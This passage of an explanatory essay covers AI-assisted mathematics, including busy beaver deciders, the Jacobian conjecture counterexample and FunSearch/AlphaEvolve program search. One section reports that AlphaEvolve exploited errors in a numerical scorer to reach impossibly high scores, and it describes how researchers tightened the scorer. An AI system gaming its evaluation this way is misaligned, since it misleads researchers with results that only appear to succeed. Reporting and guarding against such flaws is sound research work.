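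Upper bounds have moved more slowly. For R(3,3,3,3), which concerns colourings with four colours and no single-coloured triangle, the best upper bound in 2004 was 62. *An upper bound of 60 for the Ramsey number R(3,3,3,3)* (2026) lowers it to 60.

*SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) tests AI agents on both kinds of bound. It keeps a record lower bound and a record upper bound for each of ten functions, including R(n,n). To replace a record, an agent must prove in Lean that its new bound is correct, at least as good for every input, and better for at least one. Agents running Anthropic's Claude models, limited to about two hours per run, had 142 submissions accepted. Their lower bound for R(5,5) matches the best known value, 43, but their upper bound is 58, much weaker than the published 46.

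The gap is even clearer for Golomb rulers, in which every pair of marks is a different distance apart. The volunteer computing project distributed.net needed an exhaustive search to establish that the shortest one with 28 marks has length 585. An agent copied the known ruler from the literature and Lean checked it, which proved the upper bound of 585. For the lower bound, the agents could only prove that the length is at least 536. Manrique and colleagues explain that the exhaustive search left no short certificate for Lean to check.

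The benchmark's rules make the gap wider than it has to be. They limit how much computing a proof may use, to keep out brute force, and they don't yet accept certificates from SAT solvers, though Manrique and colleagues plan to allow them. These certificates can be as large as the 200-terabyte Pythagorean proof, but nobody has one for R(5,5) = 43.

### The fifth busy beaver number

The busy beaver numbers concern Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers. Each machine has an endless tape of cells, all 0 at the start, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of n states. Each state has one instruction for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. An instruction gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, and can also tell the machine to halt. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually halts.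 Tibor Radó introduced the function in 1962, and its first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, an online collaboration called bbchallenge proved that no halting five-state machine runs longer. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which the proof checker Coq verified in full.

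A five-state machine has ten instructions, each with 21 possibilities (two symbols, two directions and five states, or halting), so there are 21^10 machines, about 16.7 trillion. The proof enumerates only 181,385,789 of them, about one in 92,000. It starts each machine with no instructions and chooses each instruction only when the machine first needs it, so machines that differ only in instructions they never use count as one. Machines that are mirror images or differ only in the names of their states also count as one.

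The proof then has to establish whether each machine on the list halts. About 48 million do, which can be shown by running them. The other 133 million run forever. Running them can't prove this, so the bbchallenge contributors wrote programs called deciders, each of which recognises one kind of endless behaviour and proves that a machine with that behaviour never halts.

The simplest decider looks for loops. If a machine returns to the same state with the same symbols around its head, possibly further along the tape, it will repeat forever. This showed that about 127 million machines never halt. Another decider lists the short blocks of symbols that might appear around the head and keeps adding any block the instructions could produce from those already listed. The list may include combinations that never occur, but if it stops growing and no combination on it leads to a halt, the machine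 can't halt. This settled most of the remaining six million machines, and more specialised deciders handled a few thousand others.

Every decider failed on thirteen machines, and people had to write a separate proof for each. Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, had isolated one of them, Skelet #1, years earlier. The machine settles into a loop of more than eight billion steps, but only after more than 10^51 steps. That is too many to run one by one, so contributors first had to find rules that predict the result of long stretches of its run.

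### Antihydra and the sixth busy beaver number

A sixth state increases the number of machines to 25^12, or about 6 × 10^16. This is only about 3,600 times as many as with five states, and enumerating them is no longer the obstacle. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, maintained by the same community, counted 608 unsolved machines on 30 October 2026, treating equivalent machines as one. Contributors had run each for at least 10^13 steps. BusyBeaverWiki still listed the value as unknown on 21 November.

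BB(6) is certainly too large to reach by simply running the machine. In June 2025, a contributor known as mxdys found the current record-holding machine, which shows that BB(6) exceeds 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Here 10↑↑3 means 10^(10^10), a tower of three tens. The bound is a tower of tens whose height is a tower of tens whose height is a tower of eight tens. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that nobody could physically write such numbers out in standard notation. People find these machines by proving shortcuts for their behaviour and applying them repeatedly.

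AI has sped up work on the remaining machines. There were 1,416 left in November 2025, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025), the community's monthly newsletter. The number fell from 964 to 797 in September 2026, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) cites the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor. In a related problem, with two states and five symbols, one contributor used GPT-6 and the proof-writing system Aristotle to solve 21 of the last 60 machines in two days.

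One of the unsolved machines is Antihydra, which mxdys singled out in June 2024. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* proves that the machine's behaviour can be described by a short rule about whole numbers. The rule starts with h = 8 and a counter c = 0. Each step adds 2 to c if h is even or subtracts 1 from c if h is odd, then increases h by half its value, rounded down. The machine halts if c ever reaches −1.

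| Step | h | Even or odd | c afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | even | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | even | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | even | 6 |
| 4 | 27 | odd | 5 |
| 5 | 40 | even | 7 |
| 6 | 60 | even | 9 |

Antihydra halts only if the odd values at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. This resembles the Collatz problem, which asks whether repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. Mathematicians have very few tools for predicting how even and odd values alternate under rules like these.

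Researchers expect Antihydra to run forever. If even and odd values were equally likely and independent, c would rise by 0.5 per step on average. Let P(n) be the chance that c ever falls from n to −1, which would halt the machine. After one step, c is either n − 1 or n + 2, so P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2). The solution that equals 1 at −1 and shrinks to zero for large n is r^(n+1), where r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Contributors have followed the rule for 2^38 steps, about 275 billion, and c is now above 137 billion. Under this model, the chance that Antihydra ever halts is less than one in 10^28,000,000,000.

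The community calls such machines "probviously" non-halting. But each value of h follows from the last by a fixed rule, so the values aren't random, and nobody can prove that they behave like coin tosses forever. They are closely tied to the powers of 3/2 multiplied by a constant and rounded down. Mahler's Z-number problem, a long-standing open question in number theory, concerns the fractional parts of multiples of the same powers. Brubaker, in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, writes that deciding whether Antihydra halts seems "beyond the reach of any known mathematical technique".

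Faster programs let people simulate Antihydra for more steps, but if it never halts, simulating more steps can't prove that. After 2^38 steps, h, the number Antihydra updates at each step, has about 160 billion binary digits. Simulating the steps one by one takes time proportional to the square of the number of steps. Greg Kuperberg wrote a program that uses fast multiplication to skip over long stretches, so its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of steps.

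Solving Antihydra wouldn't be enough to determine BB(6) either. BusyBeaverWiki lists eight other machines that probably run forever, but proving it depends on solving Collatz-like problems. It also lists machines that probably halt, but only after runs too long to simulate, and any of these could affect the value of BB(6). Another machine has an estimated 40% chance of halting and a 60% chance of settling into a loop.

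### Too many cases or too hard a case

R(5,5) and BB(6) both resist exhaustive search, but they leave very different work to do.

| Question | Candidates at the start | Left after general methods | Work for each one left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is R(4,5) at most 25? | 2 × 10^90 graphs | about 58 million pairs of graphs | a small search |
| Is R(5,5) at most 43? | 7 × 10^271 graphs | about 5.6 × 10^218 graphs | a quick check |
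| Is BB(5) 47,176,870? | 1.7 × 10^13 machines | 13 machines | a separate proof |
| What is BB(6)? | 6 × 10^16 machines | 608 machines | a separate proof, in some cases of an open problem |

Any single graph with 43 points is easy to test, so an argument that excluded enough graphs at once would settle the value of R(5,5), even without any insight into individual graphs. Better arguments of this kind, together with more checking, lowered the upper bound from 48 to 46. To help, an AI system would have to find another such argument, since running existing methods faster would barely reduce the number of graphs left to check.

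An AI system that can write proofs is useful straight away for BB(6), because each machine is a separate theorem and can be worked on independently. One idea can also settle many machines that behave alike. In September 2026, mxdys removed 31 similar machines from the unsolved list in one update. But the number of unsolved machines is a poor measure of the work left, because the easier machines are solved first and the last few may need new number theory.

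A proof of the right theorem can still suddenly settle whether a machine of this kind halts. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia published a 120-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Running the machine could not have shown that it never halts, but Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the hypothesis showed this two months later.

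## Finding one counterexample in a vast space

One counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture, so a search for one can succeed even in a space far too large to search completely. The work involved varies enormously. In 1966 a computer refuted Euler's sum of powers conjecture simply by trying possibilities, but the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures weren't refuted until 2026, when AI models found ways to do it.

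### Euler's sum of powers

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for every n above 2, it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power. Three cubes can make a cube, as in 3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³, and Euler expected a fifth power to need at least five fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published a paper two sentences long with an example that uses only four:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

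They had run a direct search on a CDC 6600, then the fastest computer in the world. There are 18,163,860 ways to choose four positive whole numbers below 144, ignoring order and allowing repeats. For each choice, a program only has to add the four fifth powers and check whether the total is another fifth power. A person testing one choice a minute would need about 35 years, working nonstop. The CDC 6600 performed roughly three million operations a second, so even a crude program would have needed only minutes.

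A simple trick makes the search smaller still. A program can list the 10,296 sums of two fifth powers, subtract each sum from each possible total, and look up the difference in the same list. That takes about 1.5 million lookups, so the trick is an insight of size 12. The trick doesn't rely on any special property of fifth powers.

For fourth powers, the same conjecture was much harder to refute. The smallest counterexample is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴, and there are about 10^16 sets of three numbers below 422,481. A CDC 6600 would have needed more than a century even if it had tested one set per operation. In the late 1980s, Noam Elkies used the theory of elliptic curves to narrow the search and found the first counterexample, which was larger than this one. Roger Frye then found the smallest with a computer search that drew on Elkies's techniques.

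### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map moves each point to a new point, using a polynomial to compute each new coordinate. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and another reverses it by subtracting x² from the second coordinate. The Jacobian conjecture proposes a simple test of whether a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map.

The test uses the Jacobian determinant, which is computed from the map's derivatives and measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map can be reversed near there. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, the determinants of the two maps multiply to 1. Two polynomials can do that only if both are constant, so the determinant of a reversible map must be a nonzero constant. The conjecture is that the converse also holds, for any number of variables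 and complex coordinates. Ott-Heinrich Keller, who also made the conjecture about cubes, posed it in this general form in 1939.

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner both produced proofs of the conjecture that contained subtle errors. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, lists correct proofs of special cases, including one for polynomials of degree at most 2 in any number of variables and one for degree at most 100 in two variables.

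On 19 July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample on the social network X. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had released in June, after the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the problem. The map takes a point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. The third coordinate is easy to check by hand. At the second point, it is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample in the proof checker Isabelle within two days. They also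 proved that the conjecture fails in every higher dimension, since one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

### Conditions and free coefficients

Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* why a blind search would have been very unlikely to find this map. Its highest degree is 7, and a polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has 120 coefficients, so three of them have 360. Each term of the determinant is a product of three derivatives of degree up to 6, so the determinant can have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant one must vanish. The map's 360 coefficients must therefore satisfy 1,329 conditions (Tao's post gives 1,299, an arithmetic slip).

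Many reversible maps satisfy all the conditions, including any built from steps like adding x² to y, so the count does not show that solutions are rare in every sense. But coefficients chosen at random will almost certainly violate at least one condition.

The three polynomials in Alpöge's map have degrees 7, 6 and 4, so together they have 239 coefficients. If each can be any whole number from −12 to 12, a range just wide enough to include this map, there are about 10^334 candidates. Only 16 coefficients are nonzero. Even someone who knew that number, but not which 16, would have had about 4 × 10^46 maps to try. The candidates include other counterexamples, so the odds of a hit are better than these figures suggest, though nobody knows by how much.

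The map also has a symmetry that makes the search space far smaller. Halving x, doubling y and quadrupling z multiplies the three outputs by 4, 2 and 1/2 respectively, and the same pattern holds with any other non-zero number in place of 2. Only 20 of the 239 possible terms fit this symmetry, and restricting the search to them leaves 23 conditions on the determinant.

Van den Essen (2026) derived a counterexample by hand in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, began by choosing x + x²y + x³z as the third output, which factors as x(1 + xy + x²z). A reversible map can't have an output that factors like this, because a change of variables can turn any of its outputs into a single variable, which has no such factorization. Any map with this third output and a constant, non-zero determinant would therefore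 be a counterexample.

Van den Essen then made the other two outputs linear in z and took the simplest option at each step. With u = 1 + λxy, where λ is a number to be determined, these outputs became

u³z + y²(p₂u² + p₁u) and xu²z + y(q₂u² + q₁u + q₀).

Only six numbers were still unknown, and the remaining conditions gave λ = −2/3 and then the other five. The result is Alpöge's map with its variables rescaled.

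| Maps considered | Unknown numbers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Three polynomials of degree 7 | 360 | 1,329 |
| Degrees 7, 6 and 4 | 239 | 679 |
| The same degrees, with the scaling symmetry | 20 | 23 |
| Van den Essen's family | 6 | 9 |

All six numbers turn out to be multiples of 1/9 between −1 and 1. There are 19 such multiples, so a program could have found the answer by trying about 47 million combinations (19⁶). That is less than three times the number of choices in the search for Euler's fifth powers.

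Van den Essen already knew the answer, and a former student had pointed out that the third output of Alpöge's map factors, which suggested where to start. Before July 2026, there was little reason to pick this family, and one well-known result suggested looking elsewhere. Mathematicians had known since the early 1980s that it was enough to prove the conjecture for maps of degree 3 in every number of variables. This reduction simplifies a proof, but it can turn a small counterexample in three variables into a much larger one in many variables.

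### Why three points land on one

Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026), in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, credits a geometric explanation of the map that Andy Jiang posted a day after the counterexample, also with the help of AI. The next day, Tao posted a version that needs little more than multiplying polynomials.

Multiplying a linear polynomial as + bt by a quadratic cs² + dst + et² gives a cubic. Most cubics are the product of three different linear factors. Any of the three can be the linear polynomial, with the other two multiplied to make the quadratic, so three different pairs give the same cubic and the multiplication can't be reversed globally.

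The two factors can be recovered locally from the cubic if the linear polynomial is not also a factor of the quadratic. A slight change to the cubic then moves each factor only slightly, and one can still tell which factor was the linear one. Tao ensures that the two polynomials share no factor by requiring a²e − abd + cb² = 1, since this expression is zero whenever they do. The condition also rules out doubling one polynomial and halving the other to get a new pair with the same product.

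To get down to three dimensions, Tao also fixes the coefficient of s²t in the cubic at 1, so ad + bc = 1 and the cubic has three free coefficients. The pairs form a three-dimensional surface inside a five-dimensional space. Surprisingly, this surface is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. If a is not zero, the two equations determine d and e from a, b and c. If a is zero, they become cb² = 1 and bc = 1, which force b and c to be 1 and leave d and e free. Either way, each value of a leaves two free numbers. Tao shows that these two-dimensional slices fit together, so polynomials can convert every pair into three coordinates and back. In those coordinates, with some rescaling, multiplication becomes Alpöge's map.

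The point (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic s²t − t³/4, which equals t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). The three points that land on it are the three ways of splitting it:

| Point | Linear polynomial | Quadratic polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | st + t²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 |

This also shows where the conjecture went wrong. As two factors of a cubic approach each other, the two matching points run off to infinity, as Gao explains, rather than merging, which would make the determinant zero. The determinant only describes what happens near points at a finite distance. Sergey Pinchuk's earlier map of the real plane had been a warning. It sends different points to the same place although its determinant is never zero, but that determinant is not constant.

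Tao still had no fully satisfying reason why the surface should be ordinary space. Van Dobben de Bruyn has since proved a general criterion for exactly which choices of the second condition make it ordinary space. The explanation also led to more counterexamples. Gallagher found an infinite family the day after Alpöge's post, and Gao has built examples in four and five dimensions that do not come from adding unchanged coordinates to a three-dimensional one.

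### How Claude found the map

Alpöge posted the map without explaining how Claude had found it. Neither the prompts nor the model's output was public when Monash Lens wrote about the map that month, and van den Essen recalled in September that the method was "not at all clear" beyond the use of AI. When Claude produced a different mathematical result that August, Anthropic (2026) released detailed transcripts and Claude's explanation of how it found the result. Without a similar record for the Jacobian map, outsiders can't tell how many attempts failed, how many tokens the search used or how much Alpöge guided it. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, notes that Alpöge had spent a decade applying algorithms to problems of this kind.

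In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit, an amateur, describes trying to reconstruct the reasoning. SonOfLilit showed one copy of Claude Fable the counterexample and had it write hints for a second copy that had not seen it. The first copy removed details from the hints if the second succeeded too easily and added some if it failed. The resulting ideas included staying in three dimensions, looking for a map that sends three points to one, and combining two functions whose determinants, x and a constant divided by x, cancel. So Claude can find a counterexample from a good description of where to look. But the hints came from the answer, so the experiment can't show how Claude originally knew where to look.

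Monash Lens suggests that the hard part was finding a good way through an enormous space of maps. That may be right, but Claude could also have worked out the formula from the geometry, with hardly any search through the maps. The published formula is consistent with either explanation.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing has nearly 2n. A finer grid has more. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, the point five steps along a row is one unit away, and so is the point three steps across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point well inside the grid then has 12 others at distance one, so there are nearly 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/√65, such a point has 16 neighbors at that distance, because 65 is both 1²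 + 8² and 4² + 7².

Bigger grids allow numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in even more ways, but the gain grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

Most mathematicians believed this, so they tried to prove it. In eighty years, nobody had found an arrangement that grew substantially faster than the grid. The best upper bound, from 1984, was a multiple of n^(4/3), and lowering it seemed the natural way to make progress. But the failure to beat the grid was weak evidence that it couldn't be done, because people had tried only the kinds of arrangement they could think of.

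Computers could do little to test the belief. The conjecture is about growth as n increases, so no single arrangement can refute it, and an automated search for better arrangements could have given at most a hint. If the best possible number of pairs grew like n^1.01 rather than n, a million points would have only 15% more pairs, a difference that other factors could easily hide. Refuting the conjecture required a way to construct infinitely many arrangements and a proof that the number of pairs keeps growing fast enough.

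In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, it used tools that nobody had successfully applied to this problem before, from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. The problem was already linked to that field, since one can treat the points of a square grid as the numbers a + bi, with a and b whole, and count sums of two squares by factoring in that system. The model took the connection much further. In a companion paper in which nine mathematicians discussed the proof, Jacob Tsimerman called it "definitely an intimidating construction".

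This proof needed experts to check it, whereas anyone with a computer can check Euler's counterexample in a moment. Human mathematicians improved the result within weeks, and four of them used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

Finding a counterexample to Euler's conjecture for fifth powers required only a machine fast enough to test millions of sums. For the Jacobian conjecture, a faster machine would not have helped until someone restricted the search to the right family of maps, which made it small enough for a computer of the 1960s. No amount of speed would have settled the unit distance conjecture without an idea from another field.

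The two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture may need yet another approach. It was still open in November 2026, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026). Van den Essen's starting point, x + x²y, fails in two dimensions because it has degree 3. A theorem from 1955 shows that a two-variable map with a constant, non-zero determinant is reversible if either polynomial has prime degree. Any counterexample must have degree above 100.

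## Language models that evolve programs

Outsiders can't tell how Claude searched for the Jacobian map. Google DeepMind has been more open about two of its systems, FunSearch from 2023 and its successor AlphaEvolve from 2025. In both, a language model looks for a mathematical object by writing programs that produce it.

A person supplies a simple starting program and a scorer, a separate program that runs each candidate and rates its output. The system shows a language model a few of the best programs so far and prompts it to write a better one. It scores the new program, stores it if it works, and draws on the stored programs for the next prompt. Over thousands or millions of rounds, this amounts to a kind of evolution, with the model generating variations and the scorer selecting among them. Older evolutionary systems changed code at random, whereas a language model makes the kinds of changes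 a programmer might.

### The cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) tests FunSearch on the cap set problem. The problem concerns strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of strings that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one for a given n. With two digits there are nine strings, and the largest cap sets have four, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11.

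Mathematicians know the exact size of the largest cap set only for strings of up to six digits. There are 6,561 strings of eight digits, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search space at around 3^1,600, a number with 764 digits. The largest known cap set for eight digits had 496 strings.

The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. This fixed part, the skeleton, takes the strings in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The model only had to write the function that gives each string its priority. At the start, every string had the same priority. If the skeleton then takes the strings in numerical order, it keeps all 2^8 = 256 strings that contain no 2. It rejects any string with a 2 because that string would complete a line with two earlier ones, which are the same string with all its 2s changed to 0s and with all its 2s changed to 1s.

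After trying about a million programs, FunSearch found a priority function that produced a set of 512 strings. A computer can check the result by going through all 130,816 pairs of strings and confirming that the string that would complete each pair's line is not in the set. The function compares digits at equal distances from the two ends of a string, which helped the researchers work out a simpler description of the set by hand.

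*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports in its supplement that only 4 of 140 runs of the search reached 512, so someone repeating the experiment should expect to need about 35 runs to reach it.

The supplement also compares FunSearch with a SAT solver at finding admissible sets, which mathematicians use to combine small cap sets into large ones. The researchers ran 1,024 copies of the solver for at least 50 hours each. The solver found only the smallest of five target sets, while FunSearch found four, including one with 792 strings. Three of five FunSearch runs found that set, and each time it was highly symmetric, although fewer than 1% of such sets are. A short program tends to treat digits alike, so searching through programs favours symmetric objects. After noticing the symmetry, the researchers restricted the search to symmetric sets, and FunSearch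 found the fifth target, which has 3,003 strings.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that can rewrite whole files of code, whereas FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs to generate only thousands of programs, compared with millions for FunSearch.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4-by-4 tables of numbers. The school method uses 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 table is a 2-by-2 table of 2-by-2 blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't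 work on blocks, so they can't speed up the multiplication of larger tables.

A method with 48 multiplications is a list of 2,304 coefficients, which determine what to multiply and how to add up the results. Even if the real and imaginary parts of each coefficient could only be −1, −½, 0, ½ or 1, there would be about 10^3,221 possible lists. But a list that is slightly wrong gives slightly wrong products, so a program can start from random coefficients and keep adjusting them to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve began with a standard program of this kind and improved it in 15 changes, including adding random noise and a penalty that pushed coefficients towards whole and half numbers. Rounding the coefficients at the end made the method exact.

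The scorer ran each program from several random starts. It recorded the fewest multiplications the program achieved and the share of starts that achieved that number. A program that reached 49 more often than its predecessors therefore earned a better score, even before any program had reached 48. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in this way to improve the best known count for 14 sizes of table, but it only matched the existing counts of 23 for 3-by-3 tables and 93 for 5-by-5 tables.

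### Results on 67 problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems from several branches of mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several.

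In these experiments, AlphaEvolve mostly wrote search programs. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and can test millions of candidates in that time. One slow, compute-intensive call to the model therefore starts a large search that takes little compute.

Some of the new results hold for infinitely many cases. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. For every prime p that is one more than a multiple of 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points in a three-dimensional grid that has p points along each side and wraps around at the edges. When p is 13, for example, 697 of the 2,197 points are enough. The previous bound had the same two leading terms, so the gain was small. Google's Deep Think model wrote a proof, and another system, AlphaProof, translated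 it into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and people checked it by hand.

Matching a known result is weaker evidence of ability than improving on one. Many of the known constructions are probably the best possible, and the model sometimes seems to have recognised the problem. For several classical inequalities, it proposed the correct function, such as a bell curve, within a few attempts.

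In other cases AlphaEvolve fell short of answers that mathematicians already had. The exact constant in one version of the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality is about 1.5675, and examples can get arbitrarily close to it from below. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 on its own and about 1.533 with hints. It also looked for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, including Sidorenko's, Crouzeix's and Smale's, and found none. The conjectures remain open, because a guided search doesn't check every case.

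One failed search was useful, though. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew the strongest possible form of an inequality about the roots of polynomials, but AlphaEvolve could not find polynomials that ruled out a slightly stronger form. They realised they had overlooked one of their own conditions, that the roots add up to zero, and conjectured two stronger inequalities, which Tang later proved.

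Hints from experts made a large difference. On a problem about sets of whole numbers and their differences, AlphaEvolve could not beat the existing bound of 2.6571 until the researchers gave it code for a classical construction, after which it reached 2.6390. On another problem, just telling the system that a much better construction was possible helped. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, but the people doing it included some of the system's developers and a leading expert. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes other experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

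Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding the right combination of standard ideas and is "likely not the right tool" for problems that need a deep new idea.

### How the search exploits a faulty scorer

Programs survive if they score well, whether or not they solve the problem. Georgiev and colleagues saw this on the first problem they tried, which asked for a function whose overlap with shifted copies of itself was as large as possible. Their scorer estimated the overlap numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing very irregular functions that exploited errors in the estimate to get impossibly high scores.

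If a scorer samples a curve at 1,000 evenly spaced points, it will miss a narrow dip between two of them. A program that happens to put a dip there gets a better score, so the system keeps it, even if nobody intended the trick.

The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, whose overlap a program can compute as a simple sum. Other loopholes came from conditions that the scorer tested at only some points, and from using cheap language models as judges. On one problem, they compared a fast scorer using ordinary computer arithmetic with a slower one using exact fractions. The exact scorer is harder to exploit but can test fewer candidates in the same time.

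### What the model and the evolution each contribute

The FunSearch researchers removed parts of their system to test whether it could still find the admissible set with 3,003 strings. The full system found it in two of five runs. No run found it when they removed evolution and asked for new programs from the same starting prompt every time, or when they removed the skeleton.

They also replaced the language model with random changes to the code, tuned so that they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 strings short of the full set. StarCoder, a weaker language model, never found the full set either, but it still improved on the best bound known before FunSearch. So the search needed a language model, but a somewhat worse one could still make progress. Novikov and colleagues likewise got worse results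 from AlphaEvolve when they removed evolution or used only a small model.

Cheaper models are sometimes better value. Georgiev and colleagues compared two models on an easy problem. The cheaper one needed about twice as many calls, but its tokens cost between a fifteenth and a thirtieth as much, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, however, it could not find the most elaborate constructions.

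More recent comparisons cast doubt on the need for elaborate methods of storing and selecting programs. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems with a budget of $20 per problem. Plain repeated sampling, which uses the same prompt every time and keeps the best program, did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four. A slightly more complex method showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, and did at least as well on six.

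That method also equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems, but it was far behind on one of the hardest, the kissing number problem. The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 592 to 593, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so small differences between the methods mean little.

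How people set up the problem mattered more than the method. On a problem from Fourier analysis where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem to search a larger class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. The insights in earlier cases reduced the set of candidates, but here it helped to expand the set because the old one did not contain the better answers.

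In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave each method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, worth about four dollars, for each of 40 programming-contest problems. Some methods used refinement, in which the model repeatedly revises one program after seeing its test results.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
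| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1,402 |
| Refinement in one long chain | 36 | 1,458 |
| Refinement in short attempts, each from scratch | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve (short attempts, usually starting from the best program) | 41 | 1,542 |

Xu and colleagues compared FlashEvolve, the method they designed, with their version of ShinkaEvolve. Stored programs filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, so it could test far fewer programs than FlashEvolve. It also gained less from each program it tested. Even with twice as many tokens, it scored 108 points lower.

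These results suggest that feedback on earlier attempts helps but that a large archive of programs may not. However, Xu and colleagues tested fewer than a hundred programs per problem, whereas FunSearch needed about a million for the cap set. An archive might help more in a search that long by keeping it from settling on one idea too early.

### How well the records have held up

Many of the records are small improvements, and some were soon beaten. For one inequality about functions overlapping with themselves, where a higher bound is better, AlphaEvolve raised the bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 with a more conventional method. After seeing that result, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for several more hours and got 0.961.

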